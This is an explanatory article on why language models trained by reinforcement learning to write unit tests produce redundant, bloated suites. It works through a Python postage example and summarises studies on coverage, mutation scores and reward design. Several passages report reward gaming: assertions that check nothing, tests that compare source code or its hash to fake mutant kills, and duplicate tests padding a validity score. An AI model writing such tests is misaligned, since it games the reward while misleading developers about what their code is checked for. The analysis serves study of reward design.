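# Redundant tests and suite bloat when test generators are rewarded for coverage

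## What makes a test redundant?

A unit test is a short program that checks one piece of code, usually a single function. It prepares an input, runs the function on it and compares the result with an expected value. This comparison is called an assertion. Programmers collect these tests in a test suite and rerun it whenever the code changes, so that a test will fail if the change breaks something. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 105 papers that use language models for unit testing, cites an estimate that developers spend more than 15% of their time writing unit tests.

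Some researchers use reinforcement learning to train a model to write tests. A training program runs the model's tests, converts the outcome into a number called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. The reward usually depends on how much of the code the tests run or how many planted faults they detect. With or without this training, models often write several tests that check the same thing. This leads to suite bloat, in which the suite grows without a matching increase in the faults it can detect. Surplus tests are hard to identify because no test is redundant by itself.

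### A function with ten branches

The Python function below prices a shipment from its kind and the weights of its items. A branch is one of the ways execution can go at a decision. The function has ten branches if each case of the `match` statement counts as one, though some tools count differently.

```python
def postage(kind, weights):
    match kind:
        case "parcel":            # branch 1
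            price = 0
            for w in weights:     # branch 2: next item; branch 3: none left
                if w < 2:
                    price += 3    # branch 4
                else:
                    price += 5    # branch 5
        case "crate":
            price = 40            # branch 8
        case "pallet":
            price = 90            # branch 9
        case _:
            return None           # branch 10
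    if sum(weights) > 20:
        return price + 15         # branch 7
    else:
        return price              # branch 6
```

Five tests make up its suite.

| Test | Assertion | Branches executed |
|---|---|---|
| A | `postage("parcel", [1, 4]) == 8` | 1–6 |
| B | `postage("parcel", [1, 19]) == 8` | 1–6 |
| C | `postage("parcel", [1, 29]) == 23` | 1–5, 7 |
| D | `postage("crate", [30]) == 55` and `postage("pallet", [50]) == 105` | 7–9 |
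| E | `postage("tube", [1]) is None` | 10 |

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a test or a suite executes. Test A covers six of the ten branches, and the five tests together cover all ten. Tests A, D and E also cover all ten without the other two.

B can catch a bug that A misses, even though it runs exactly the same branches and so looks redundant by this measure. The weights in B add up to 20, the heaviest load allowed without a surcharge. If a programmer had typed `>=` where the function has `>`, B would get 23 instead of 8 and fail, but A would still pass because its load weighs only 5.

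Mutation testing looks for such differences systematically. A tool makes copies of the reference implementation, the version of the code that counts as correct, and puts one small artificial fault in each copy, which is then called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the reference implementation and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test in the suite kills. The tool built for the training runs in *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes six kinds of edit, including swapping `+` for `-` and changing `<` to `<=`. Some edits don't change the program's behaviour. No test can kill the resulting equivalent mutants, and tools try to filter them out.

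Take five mutants of `postage`. M1 adds 4 instead of 3 for a light item, M2 changes `> 20` to `>= 20`, M3 subtracts the surcharge of 15 instead of adding it, M4 sets the pallet price to 91, and M5 returns 0 for an unknown kind. A kill matrix records which test kills which mutant:

| Test | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | kills | – | – | – | – |
| B | kills | kills | – | – | – |
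| C | kills | – | kills | – | – |
| D | – | – | kills | kills | – |
| E | – | – | – | – | kills |

The whole suite has a mutation score of 5/5. Removing B lowers the score to 4/5 but leaves branch coverage at 100%, so B is redundant to A by branch coverage but not by mutation score. A is redundant to B by both measures, because removing A from a suite that contains B lowers neither.

### Redundant to which suite?

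Under the standard definition, given in *A Methodology for Controlling the Size of a Test Suite* (Harrold, Gupta and Soffa, 1993), a test case is redundant if other tests in the suite provide the same coverage. Coverage here means any measure of completeness, not only lines and branches. Chen and Lau (1995) call a test redundant if the remaining tests still satisfy the testing objective. Under both definitions, whether a test is redundant depends on the test itself, the rest of the suite and the chosen criterion.

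In symbols, let v(S) be the value of a suite S under some criterion, for instance the number of branches it covers or of mutants it kills. The marginal gain of a test t is

v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S),

the value of the suite with the test minus its value without it. The test is redundant to S, under that criterion, when the gain is zero.

Test C's marginal gain depends on S. It is one when S contains only A, because C adds branch 7, but zero when S also contains D, which already reaches that branch. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give another example in *TestDecision*, using a real function that first corrects processor counts and then fills in missing benchmark values. A test that checks both steps adds nothing to a suite that already has a separate test for each, but it does add something to a suite that has only one of them.

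A gain of this kind can shrink as the suite grows but cannot increase, because whatever C would add to a large suite, it would also add to any smaller suite inside it. Functions with this property are called submodular. Coverage and mutation score are both submodular, as Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues note, as long as every test gives the same result each time it runs.

Counting redundant tests one by one can overstate how many can be removed. In the suite of five, three tests are each redundant to the other four by branches: A (because of B), B (because of A) and C. Only two of them can be removed together, because deleting both A and B loses branch 6. A percentage of redundant tests is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it counts tests that could each be removed alone or tests that could all be removed together.

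### Same text, same branches, same mutants, same faults

Four criteria matter in practice, and they come apart more often than one might expect.

The crudest criterion compares the text of the tests. Zhu and colleagues describe models that assert f(2)=4 several times in one suite. An exact copy is also redundant by every other criterion, at least if the code behaves the same way on each run. When tests are not exact copies, their wording is a poor guide to redundancy. Reversing the two weights in A changes the text, but the test still covers the same branches and kills the same mutants. Replacing the 4 in A with 19 gives B.

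Branch coverage is quick to compute, but it doesn't measure what a test asserts. A test that runs `postage("parcel", [1, 19])` and asserts only that the result `is not None` covers the same six branches as B and kills none of the five mutants. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, give coverage no weight in their training reward, partly because they expect a model to exploit it with such assertions. *A Tester-Assisted Methodology for Test Redundancy Detection* warns that detection from coverage information can also label many tests redundant when they are not, and it would mislabel B. For suites that language models write, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) finds only a weak correlation between coverage and mutation score among suites by the same model, though coverage is better at telling one model from another.

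Kills take the assertion into account, so they are the stricter measure of whether two tests do the same work. But a test can also kill mutants without checking any behaviour. During the development of *Testuary* (2026), a test generator, the developers occasionally saw tests that compared the source code, or a hash of it, with a fixed value. Such a test fails on every mutant, so adding one to the suite for `postage` would make all of A to E redundant by mutants. *Testuary* now detects and removes these tests.

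Ideally, we would know whether two tests detect the same real faults, the ones that programmers actually make. Nobody has a full list of those, so researchers use substitutes, usually mutants. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which mutation score tracks the detection of real faults fairly closely. On one benchmark of programming-contest problems, they replace mutants with wrong solutions that human contestants submitted. The example shows how mutants can miss a fault. Suppose the programmer writes `w <= 2` instead of `w < 2`. Tests A to E all pass, despite full coverage and a perfect mutation score, because no item in them weighs exactly 2. The assertion `postage("parcel", [1, 2]) == 8` would fail on the faulty code. Yet it is redundant to the five tests by branches and by mutants, since it runs branches 1 to 6 and kills only M1. A sixth mutant with the same edit would have exposed the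 difference, so whether a test is redundant by mutants depends on which mutants were chosen.

### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the criterion becomes a reward, so the choice of criterion affects what the model writes next. The model in training is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the tests it may write. One output sampled from the policy is a rollout, which may contain a single test or a whole suite. The reward may also apply to either. A per-test reward scores each test independently of the others, while a suite-level reward gives the suite one score that all its tests share.

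Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each function, the training program samples a group of K rollouts and scores them. It then computes for each rollout i an advantage, in its simplest form

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K)/K,

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. Zhu and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the group. If four suites score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.6 and the advantages are −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. The update makes the last suite more probable and the first less so, and leaves the middle two roughly where they were. Two features of this matter for redundancy. Only differences within the group count, so a good suite among equally good ones teaches the model nothing. And in standard GRPO every token of a rollout (the word fragments in which the model writes) receives the same advantage, whichever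 test in the suite it belongs to.

A reward that distinguishes between tests in the same suite needs the kill matrix, or something close to it. Ordinary mutation tools report only a total for the suite, so Huang and colleagues had to extend theirs to record whether each test killed each mutant, passed on it or never ran against it.

### What the extra tests cost

The most visible effect of redundant tests is longer running time. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports averages of 9,012 and 11,769 tests per suite in the open-source projects behind two common benchmarks. A full run takes 23 minutes and 49 seconds, while a selection of about nine tests for the task at hand takes 52 seconds. The difference overstates redundancy, because many of the omitted tests are just irrelevant to that task, but it shows how long rerunning everything takes. Large companies rerun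 tests many times a day. The 6,500 developers in *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (2025) trigger about 28 million test executions daily, using up to 37,000 virtual processors at once.

Suites also tend to grow because people add tests when the program changes but rarely remove any, since it is hard to tell which ones are no longer necessary (Harrold and colleagues, 1993). *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010) describes suites growing with the software until running every test often takes too many resources. Coding agents may speed up this growth. In the agent-run codebase of *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), unit tests went from about 6,400 to 10,913 over 122 rounds of development, and a full regression run went from about 90 minutes to 150. These are the project's own figures, and some or most of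 the new tests may well have been needed.

Reviewers also have to read the tests. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examines pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from five coding agents. Pull requests that included test changes were larger for every agent, and they took longer to close for every agent except OpenAI's Codex. For GitHub Copilot, the median time to close was 24 hours with test changes and 5.5 hours without. The comparison does not control for size, so it cannot separate the burden of reviewing tests from that of reviewing a larger change.

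Developers must also maintain redundant tests after review. If the price of a light item in `postage` rises from 3 to 4, someone must correct the expected values in A, B and C, although one of those tests would have been enough to flag the change. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Among pull requests of equal size in the same repository, the odds of adding tests were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high when an agent took part, and the odds of deleting tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high. The study did not measure redundancy, but redundant tests would be expected to accumulate when more tests are added and fewer are deleted.

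Finally, surplus tests add compute when tests serve as training rewards, though the sources disagree about how much. In training a model to write code, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) runs 2,048 programs against their tests at every step. This takes 427.2 seconds on 384 processor cores, or about 80 core-seconds per program if all the cores are busy. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports 5.1 seconds per program, with an average of 39 tests per problem and testing stopped at the first failure, and calls this negligible compared with the time spent sampling from the model and updating it. On those figures, a few surplus tests would hardly matter.

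Training a model to write tests is a different case because filling in a kill matrix requires running every test on every mutant. Five tests and five mutants take 25 runs, and each duplicate test adds five more. Huang and colleagues exclude functions with more than 500 mutants from their main evaluation to keep it tractable. Preparing the mutants in advance cut the time to score one rollout from about 110 seconds to about one second, but running tests and mutants still took around 60% of training time.

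## How redundant are the suites that language models write?

Researchers measure redundancy in three main ways. They count tests with zero marginal gain, delete tests at random and see how much the suite loses, or compute the rank of the matrix that records what each test covers or kills. These measures can disagree widely about the same suite, as the five tests for `postage` show.

### Three measures applied to `postage`

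The share of tests with zero marginal gain depends on which tests each one is compared with. If each test is compared with the rest of the finished suite, A, B and C all add no branches, so 60% of the suite is redundant. If each test is compared only with earlier ones, the share depends on the order. In the order A to E, only B adds nothing, because C is the first test to reach branch 7, so the share is 20%. If the model had written D and E first, followed by A, B and C, both B and C would have added nothing, and the share would be 40%.

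Random removal avoids this choice. An experimenter deletes a fixed share of the tests at random and records how far the score falls. If many tests catch the same fault, at least one will probably survive. If the experimenter deletes 60% of a large suite, a fault that only one test catches has a 60% chance of going unnoticed. The chance is about 8% (0.6 to the fifth power) for a fault that five tests catch, and below 1% for one that ten tests catch.

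Deleting two of the five `postage` tests at random leaves an average branch coverage of 86% and an average mutation score of 74%. But keeping A, D and E would still cover every branch, and keeping B, D and E would still kill every mutant. So random removal shows how much the tests overlap on average, but not how small the suite could be.

The rank is calculated from a matrix with one row per test, which has a 1 for each branch the test runs and a 0 for each branch it doesn't. It is the size of the largest independent set of rows, meaning a set in which no row can be made by adding or subtracting multiples of the others. A and B have identical rows, so only one of them counts. The rows of A, C, D and E are independent, so the rank is 4, although three tests are enough for full coverage.

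The numbers differ because coverage takes the union of what the tests run, while rank depends on whether adding and subtracting other rows can produce a given row. C adds nothing to the union of A and D, but no combination of the other rows produces C's row. Only A and B could supply branches 1 to 5, and both also run branch 6, which C doesn't run.

C is still useful for locating a fault. Suppose a bug in a branch makes every test that runs it fail. A bug in branch 6 makes A fail but not C, while a bug in branch 1 makes both fail. A programmer who had kept only A, D and E would see the same result in both cases. Rank therefore relates to telling faults apart, which can take more tests than detecting them. The rank can't be smaller than the number of tests needed for full coverage, because if none of the independent tests ran a branch, no combination of their rows could contain it, and so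 no test in the suite could run it either.

| Measure | By branches | By mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with zero gain over all the others | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Tests with zero gain over earlier ones (order A to E) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Average score after deleting two at random | 86% | 74% |
| Rank | 4 | 5 |
| Fewest tests that keep the full score | 3 | 3 |

By kills, a rank of 5 would suggest that the suite has no redundancy at all, even though two of its tests could go.

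Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, compute the rank of a matrix for each programming-contest problem. The matrix has a row for each wrong program that contestants submitted and a column for each official test, with a 1 wherever a program fails a test. They treat the rank as the number of independent error patterns and as an upper bound on the number of tests a problem needs. The rank is below 20 for most problems and approaches 30 for some. In a small example with four tests and a rank of 3, they keep three tests to tell the errors apart, although two of the four would reject every wrong program.

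### Later tests add little

The most direct figures for suites written by a model come from a pilot study that Zhu and colleagues ran to motivate their training method. They asked CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write tests, for 20 tests on each problem in HumanEval+, a benchmark of Python programming problems. The first quarter of the tests, typically five, achieved over 85% of the mutation score of the full set. About 60% of the later assertions targeted branches where earlier tests had already killed every mutant.

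Zhu and colleagues conclude that the last three quarters of the generation is wasted effort, which is probably too strong. Some decline is inevitable because mutation score is submodular, and the final 15% of the score may include the mutants that are hardest to kill. The 60% figure is better evidence of repetition, though the description of the pilot is unclear about where the later assertions begin. A test aimed at a branch with no surviving mutants may also catch a real fault that none of the mutants resembles, as the parcel with an item weighing exactly 2 did.

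The same paper's main experiments also suggest that longer suites aren't necessarily better. On HumanEval+, CodeRM-8B wrote an average of 7.61 tests per problem and killed 45.53% of the mutants. Qwen3-14B, a larger general-purpose model, killed 58.69% with 5.12 tests. It also killed more mutants with fewer tests on the other two benchmarks. The models differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy, but it means that the number of tests is a poor guide to what a suite can detect.

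A model may repeat itself because it doesn't know what its tests have covered. Wang and colleagues tried telling it in a pilot with 3,909 real-world Python functions and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote five tests per function, either all at once, one at a time with the earlier tests shown, or one at a time with a report of the lines and branches still uncovered. Coverage rose steeply over the first two tests and flattened from the third. The report made little difference, as the table shows for the two one-at-a-time settings.

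| Model | Report of uncovered code | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Tests that run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | no | 52.43% | 43.52% | 33.81% | 16.89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | yes | 52.34% | 43.49% | 33.81% | 16.43% |
| CodeLlama-7B | no | 40.34% | 39.03% | 28.07% | 8.66% |
| CodeLlama-7B | yes | 38.17% | 39.05% | 27.68% | 8.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 40.97% | 38.47% | 28.14% | 13.98% |
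| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 40.05% | 41.05% | 27.06% | 13.48% |

About half the lines or more were still uncovered, so the models had not run out of code to cover. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the models' inability to plan a suite test by test, which their training method is meant to correct. A simpler explanation for at least part of the plateau may be that few of the tests work. Only 9% to 17% run correctly (last column), so a suite of five contains less than one working test on average. A test that crashes before it reaches the uncovered branch adds nothing, even if the model chose the right branch. Llama-3.1-8B gained some branch coverage from the report, but the share of its tests with valid syntax fell from 96.52% to 90.51%. The pilot therefore shows that these models didn't use the feedback, but it can't show how much of the plateau comes from tests that repeat one another.

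Both pilots appeared in 2026 but used small models that were already old by then, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages from the systems that programmers use now. Luo and colleagues provide a partial check with somewhat stronger models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. For each contest problem, they started with as many model-generated tests as the rank of the problem's matrix and increased the number to as much as five times the rank. The share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose most between one and two times the rank and flattened between three and five times.

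So the plateau also appears with larger models, but later. Luo and colleagues left out problems with a rank below 5, so doubling the starting number means at least ten tests. They think the extra tests mostly confirm failures that earlier tests had found, but they did not count how many do. Invalid tests also complicate this result, since only 24% to 69% of GPT-4o's tests were valid, depending on how the researchers had it produce them.

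### Official test suites repeat themselves too

Tests written without language models can be repetitive too. *HARDTESTGEN* compares the official tests for 500 randomly chosen problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site, with tests that GPT-4o helped to produce. GPT-4o writes some of the test inputs directly and writes small programs that generate others, including inputs meant to break particular wrong solutions. The researchers deleted tests at random from both sets and measured precision, the share of correct programs among those that pass all the remaining tests.

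Removing 60% of the tests lowered precision by only 0.63% for the official suites and by 5.94% for the generated ones. By this measure, the official suites were much more redundant. Nearly every wrong program they caught must have failed several tests, or many more would have passed the reduced suites. Suite size may explain part of the difference, since a long suite that loses 60% of its tests still has more left than a short one. The official tests also determine which AtCoder programs count as correct in the paper's main evaluation. If the removal experiment used the same labels, the official suites started with 100% precision by definition.

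The small loss doesn't mean that 60% of the official tests were unnecessary, because precision depends on which wrong programs the researchers happen to have, and common mistakes dominate most collections. Luo and colleagues show this on 100 problems with tests from Claude Sonnet 4. Tests generated with one method rejected close to 100% of all the wrong programs, but only a little over 50% of a small, varied selection that excluded repeated and trivial errors. If a test is the only one to catch a rare fault, removing it would hardly change a precision figure averaged over thousands of ordinary faults.

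A case study in the same paper shows overlap in an official suite. The problem is to find the largest and smallest values in a window that slides along a list. Luo and colleagues reduced 96 wrong programs to eight independent ones and printed the results of those eight on ten official tests. One test rejects none of the eight programs, and two others reject the same pair. Four well-chosen tests would reject all eight. The rank is 8, so the gap between detecting faults and telling them apart is even wider than in `postage`.

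### Tests that agents add to real repositories

Benchmark suites start from scratch, but a coding agent usually adds tests to a project that already has some. Its tests can therefore duplicate tests that people wrote years ago. This duplication matters more as agents write more tests, and Haque and colleagues find that a growing share of agents' pull requests include them.

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, come closest to measuring marginal gain in this setting. They collected 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. For 64 merged Java pull requests and 605 in Python that changed both code and tests, they ran the repository's entire suite with and without the agent's test changes and compared how many of the newly added executable lines each run covered. The difference is the marginal gain of all the test changes in a pull request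 taken together.

On average, the agents' tests raised coverage of the new lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In Java, the tests raised coverage in 14 of the 17 pull requests that added a feature, but in only 8 of the 29 that fixed a bug.

Some pull requests without a coverage gain still contain useful tests. Dipongkor and colleagues found that in 42.2% of the Java cases, existing tests already ran every new line. Further tests could still check the results of those lines more strictly, which line coverage doesn't measure. Other Java pull requests only edited existing tests, or deleted more than they added.

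Only 8% of the Python pull requests without a coverage gain had already reached full coverage, so the existing tests left plenty of room for improvement. About three quarters of these pull requests added new tests that ran code other than the lines the agent had just written. It is unknown whether that other code already had adequate tests. The new tests may therefore be useless for checking the agent's change without duplicating any existing test.

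Milanese and colleagues compare agents with people more directly. In the 95 Java repositories they could build, they found no difference in how well pull requests with and without an agent's participation covered their own code changes. Agents' greater tendency to add tests therefore didn't come with measurably better coverage. The odds that a new test checked a result were 1.71 times as high in agent-supported pull requests, so those tests may catch faults that coverage misses. Among pull requests that changed only tests, those with an agent's participation covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they exercised. That would fit a pattern of agents adding more tests that each cover less, but the estimate rests on only 11 repositories, and the study doesn't measure what each test adds to the existing suite.

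## Why does scoring tests one at a time produce near-duplicates?

Language models repeat themselves even before they are trained to cover branches or kill mutants, as the pilot with CodeRM-8B showed. Reinforcement learning could reduce or increase this repetition, depending on the reward. Scoring each test separately increases it, because a copy of the highest-scoring test gets the same score as the original.

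### A sum counts the same branch again

Suppose the training program gives each test one point for every branch of `postage` it runs. A, B and C earn 6 points each, D earns 3 and E earns 1. A model that writes A, B and C earns 18 points and covers seven branches. If it writes A, D and E instead, it earns only 10 points but covers all ten branches. Three copies of A also earn 18 points but cover only six branches.

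The score and the coverage come apart because the sum counts a branch once for every test that runs it. If n_b is the number of tests in the suite that run branch b, then

total score = Σ_b n_b,

while coverage is the number of branches for which n_b is at least 1. In the suite of A, B and C, branches 1 to 5 count three times, branch 6 twice and branch 7 once, which makes 18.

Counting mutants killed instead of branches covered doesn't solve the problem. B kills two of the five mutants, so three copies of B score 6 points but still kill only those two. B, D and E together kill all five mutants and score 5 points.

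During training, the model draws its tests at random. If π(t) is the probability of test t and r(t) is its score, K independent draws earn on average

K · Σ_t π(t) r(t).

This expression is linear in the probabilities, so a policy can reach the maximum by always writing one test with the highest score. Coverage favours a different policy. If p_b is the probability that a single draw runs branch b, the expected number of branches covered is

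Σ_b [1 − (1 − p_b)^K].

Each increase in p_b now adds less than the one before, so it helps to spread probability over tests that reach different branches. With three draws, a policy that always writes A covers six branches. A policy that chooses A, D or E with equal probability covers 7.04 on average, although its tests earn an average of 3.3 points each instead of 6. With ten draws, the mixed policy covers 9.8 on average, while the policy that always writes A still covers six.

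*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists CURE and UTRL among the representative work on test generation. CURE, introduced in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) by a different team from *TestDecision*'s, scores tests one at a time. For each programming problem, one model writes 16 programs and, in separate rollouts, 16 tests. The training code runs every program on every test and uses tests supplied with the problem to decide which programs are correct. If all the correct programs pass a generated test, the test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails it, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes.

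Suppose 10 of the 16 programs are wrong and a good test rejects 7 of them. The test earns 7 points, and so does every copy of it, because the formula has no term for the other tests.

The formula comes from an analysis of how people use such tests, which is to pick the program that passes the most of them. Let p_u be the probability that a generated test is correct, p₀₁ the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p₀₀ the probability that a wrong program passes an incorrect one. CURE's reward for a test estimates

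μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀.

If μ is positive, the chance that a correct program fails to beat a wrong one is at most about e^(−μ²m/8), where m is the number of tests, so it approaches zero as m grows. This bound assumes that each test's verdict on a wrong program is an independent random draw. Copies violate that assumption, since a wrong program that passes one copy passes them all. Sixteen copies of a test therefore distinguish programs no better than one copy does, even though they add 16 to m.

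Wang and colleagues measure how many tests are correct and how well the tests select programs, so the effect of training on redundancy is unknown. One result is consistent with growing overlap between tests. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct tests from 35.7% to 81.4%, but the benefit of using the model's tests to choose among 16 programs, compared with writing a single program, fell from 11.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit could also have fallen because the programs became more similar, and it grew on three of the other four benchmarks.

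### Training narrows the range of tests

A, B and C have equal scores, so which of them the model ends up writing most often also depends on how often it wrote each one before training on the reward. A light parcel with two items is probably a common example in pretraining data. Suppose the model starts by writing A 40% of the time, B and C 10% each, and D and E 20% each. The average score is then 4.4.

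In a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each test, the expected push on that number is the test's probability multiplied by its advantage:

| Test | Starting probability | Score | Advantage | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 6 | +1.6 | +0.64 |
| B | 10% | 6 | +1.6 | +0.16 |
| C | 10% | 6 | +1.6 | +0.16 |
| D | 20% | 3 | −1.4 | −0.28 |
| E | 20% | 1 | −3.4 | −0.68 |

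Training makes D and E less likely, although they are the only tests for crates, pallets and unknown kinds. It also raises the probability of A four times as strongly as that of B, because the model writes A more often.

Once a test becomes rare, it is unlikely to recover. If D's probability falls to 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight tests will contain it, and it will usually score below average in those groups. Groups containing only A, B and C don't help D either, because their tests all score the same and so have an advantage of zero.

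A real model produces all its tests from the same parameters instead of storing a separate number for each, so reinforcing A probably also reinforces other parcels with two light items. This may be why the result is often near-duplicates instead of exact copies. Zhu and colleagues describe a collapse into simple, repetitive tests when their reward doesn't depend on earlier kills.

Training programs usually restrain such changes with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the textbook solution, the best policy with this penalty is

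π(t) ∝ π₀(t) · e^(r(t)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and β is the weight of the penalty. Huang and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the reward were the share of branches covered, that weight would still allow the odds of A against D to rise by a factor of 20, and the odds of A against E by a factor of about 150. CURE uses a weight of 0.01, although its rewards are on a different scale. The penalty can keep some variety alive, but it also preserves the original model's preference for A over B.

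The risk of failure also pushes the model toward cases it can work out reliably. A test with a wrong expected value fails on the reference implementation, and most rewards give such a test nothing or a penalty. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write a snippet of test code, which may contain several assertions. In the basic design, a snippet that crashes loses 2 points, one with a wrong expected value loses 1.5, and one that passes earns the share of branches it covers.

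Under this reward, a snippet that covers 60% of the branches and passes 95% of the time earns 0.495 on average. A snippet that covers every branch must pass about 80% of the time to earn as much. Tests from the untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model passed far less often, only 20% to 40% of the time on three benchmarks.

In two experiments, researchers rewarded tests only for being valid. Wang and colleagues replaced CURE's reward with one point for any test that all the correct programs pass. After 100 training steps, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes UTRL, which normally combines a reward for valid tests with one for catching faulty programs. When Lee and colleagues rewarded validity alone, the share of valid tests rose from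 57.2% to 64.3%, but the tests became worse at selecting programs. The researchers did not count duplicates in either experiment, but tests that stay with easy cases have fewer behaviours to choose from, so they would probably overlap more.

### One score for the whole suite

Scoring the suite as a unit removes the double counting. In UTRL, one model writes a set of tests and another writes eight programs for the same problem. The training code discards any test that a known correct solution fails. It then computes a discrimination reward, the share of the eight programs that fail at least one remaining test. If one test rejects five programs, adding a copy of it leaves the reward at 5/8.

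Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches using the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and 4,500 training problems. They used each method's tests to choose among 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B. The chosen program was correct for 14.1% of problems with UTRL's tests and 9.7% with CURE's. With programs by Qwen3-14B, the figures were 15.9% and 12.7%. The results fit the idea that a suite-level reward produces tests that complement one another, but other differences could also explain them. For example, a model trained with UTRL writes its tests in one output and can see the earlier ones as it writes, whereas CURE samples each test separately. The comparison also doesn't measure how many tests overlap.

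A suite-level reward still can't tell the model which tests earned the score. Take a group of four suites for `postage`, rewarded by the number of branches they cover:

| Suite | Branches covered | Advantage given to every token |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, E | 10 | +1.5 |
| A, B, D, E | 10 | +1.5 |
| A, B, C | 7 | −1.5 |
| A, A, E | 7 | −1.5 |

B adds no branch to either suite that contains it. Training makes it more likely because of the second suite and less likely because of the third. In the second suite, B shares the credit for branches that D and E added. In the last suite, E is penalized as much as the two copies of A, even though it covers a branch that no other test reaches.

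Over many groups, these errors tend to cancel out. If B never changes a suite's score or the tests that follow it, the training signal for B averages zero. The shared advantage therefore mainly adds noise and doesn't systematically favour or remove duplicates. The suites with and without B both score 10, so training doesn't discourage a model that already tends to write B. A strict limit on the number of tests would discourage it, because B would then take the place of a test that might add something.

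Length has a small effect through the GRPO formula that Lee and colleagues use, which averages the update over the tokens of each rollout. When a suite scores below average, extra tests spread the penalty over more tokens, so each token's probability is lowered less. When a suite scores above average, the averaging favours shorter output.

Near-duplicates can also increase a suite-level reward when it is uncertain whether each test will be valid. With UTRL's usual settings, 57.2% of the tests are valid. Writing a second test for the same behaviour raises the chance that at least one is valid from 57% to 82%, provided the errors are independent. An exact copy doesn't raise that chance, because it is invalid whenever the original is. If both tests are valid, one of them is redundant, but there is no way to tell that when they are written.

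### When an average pays for padding

Many suite-level rewards also include the share of tests that pass on the reference implementation. This term is meant to discourage invalid tests, but a model can raise it by repeating a valid one. If two of three tests pass, adding three copies of a passing test raises the share from 2/3 to 5/6, although the suite checks nothing new.

Huang and colleagues' basic reward weights this share at 0.2 and the mutation score at 0.8. The three copies would increase the reward by 0.033, as much as killing another 4.2% of the mutants. Padding isn't inevitable, however. A plain GRPO baseline trained on this reward wrote longer suites on only one of five benchmarks, with at most five tests counted per suite.

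Deleting the failing test raises the share even more, to 1, because both remaining tests pass. An average can therefore push towards very short suites as well as padded ones. When Lee and colleagues used a plain average for validity, the model ended up producing only a handful of trivial tests.

To remove the advantage of a very short suite, they divide the number of valid tests by 12 whenever the suite has fewer than 12. But this also rewards copies. The validity reward has a weight of 0.15, so each valid test up to the twelfth adds 0.0125 to the total, even if it repeats an earlier one. The discrimination reward has a weight of 0.85, so catching one more of the eight faulty programs adds 0.106. Nine copies of a valid test therefore add slightly more to the total than catching another faulty program.

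A new test with only a 50% chance of being valid still earns more than a copy on average if, when valid, it has at least a 12% chance of catching a program that the others missed. The incentive to copy matters most when the suite already catches all eight programs, or when the model can't think of a case that would catch another. A safe copy then earns more than a new test that may be invalid. UTRL's prompt asks for exactly 12 tests and tells the model to avoid duplicates, but neither part of the reward enforces the second instruction.

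### A steeper reward for the last branches

Shi and colleagues found that their basic coverage reward led the model to favour happy-path tests, which follow the ordinary route through the code, and to overlook boundary conditions. They attribute this to a diminishing reward at high coverage. That explanation is doubtful if the reward is linear, because the last branch then earns as much as the first. A more likely cause is the risk that the test will fail, since the remaining branches often need unusual inputs whose results are harder to predict.

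Their remedy makes the reward rise more steeply as coverage c, the share of branches covered, approaches 1:

r = (e^(αc) − 1)/(e^α − 1).

The constant α controls the steepness. Here is its effect on snippets for `postage` with α = 3, a value chosen only for illustration:

| Assertions taken from | Branches covered | Linear reward | Exponential reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| D | 3 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
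| A | 6 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| A, B and C | 7 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| A and D | 9 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| A, D and E | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding E to a snippet that contains A and D now increases the reward by 0.27 instead of 0.10. Adding B to A still doesn't increase the reward, because the reward depends on the branches the whole snippet covers.

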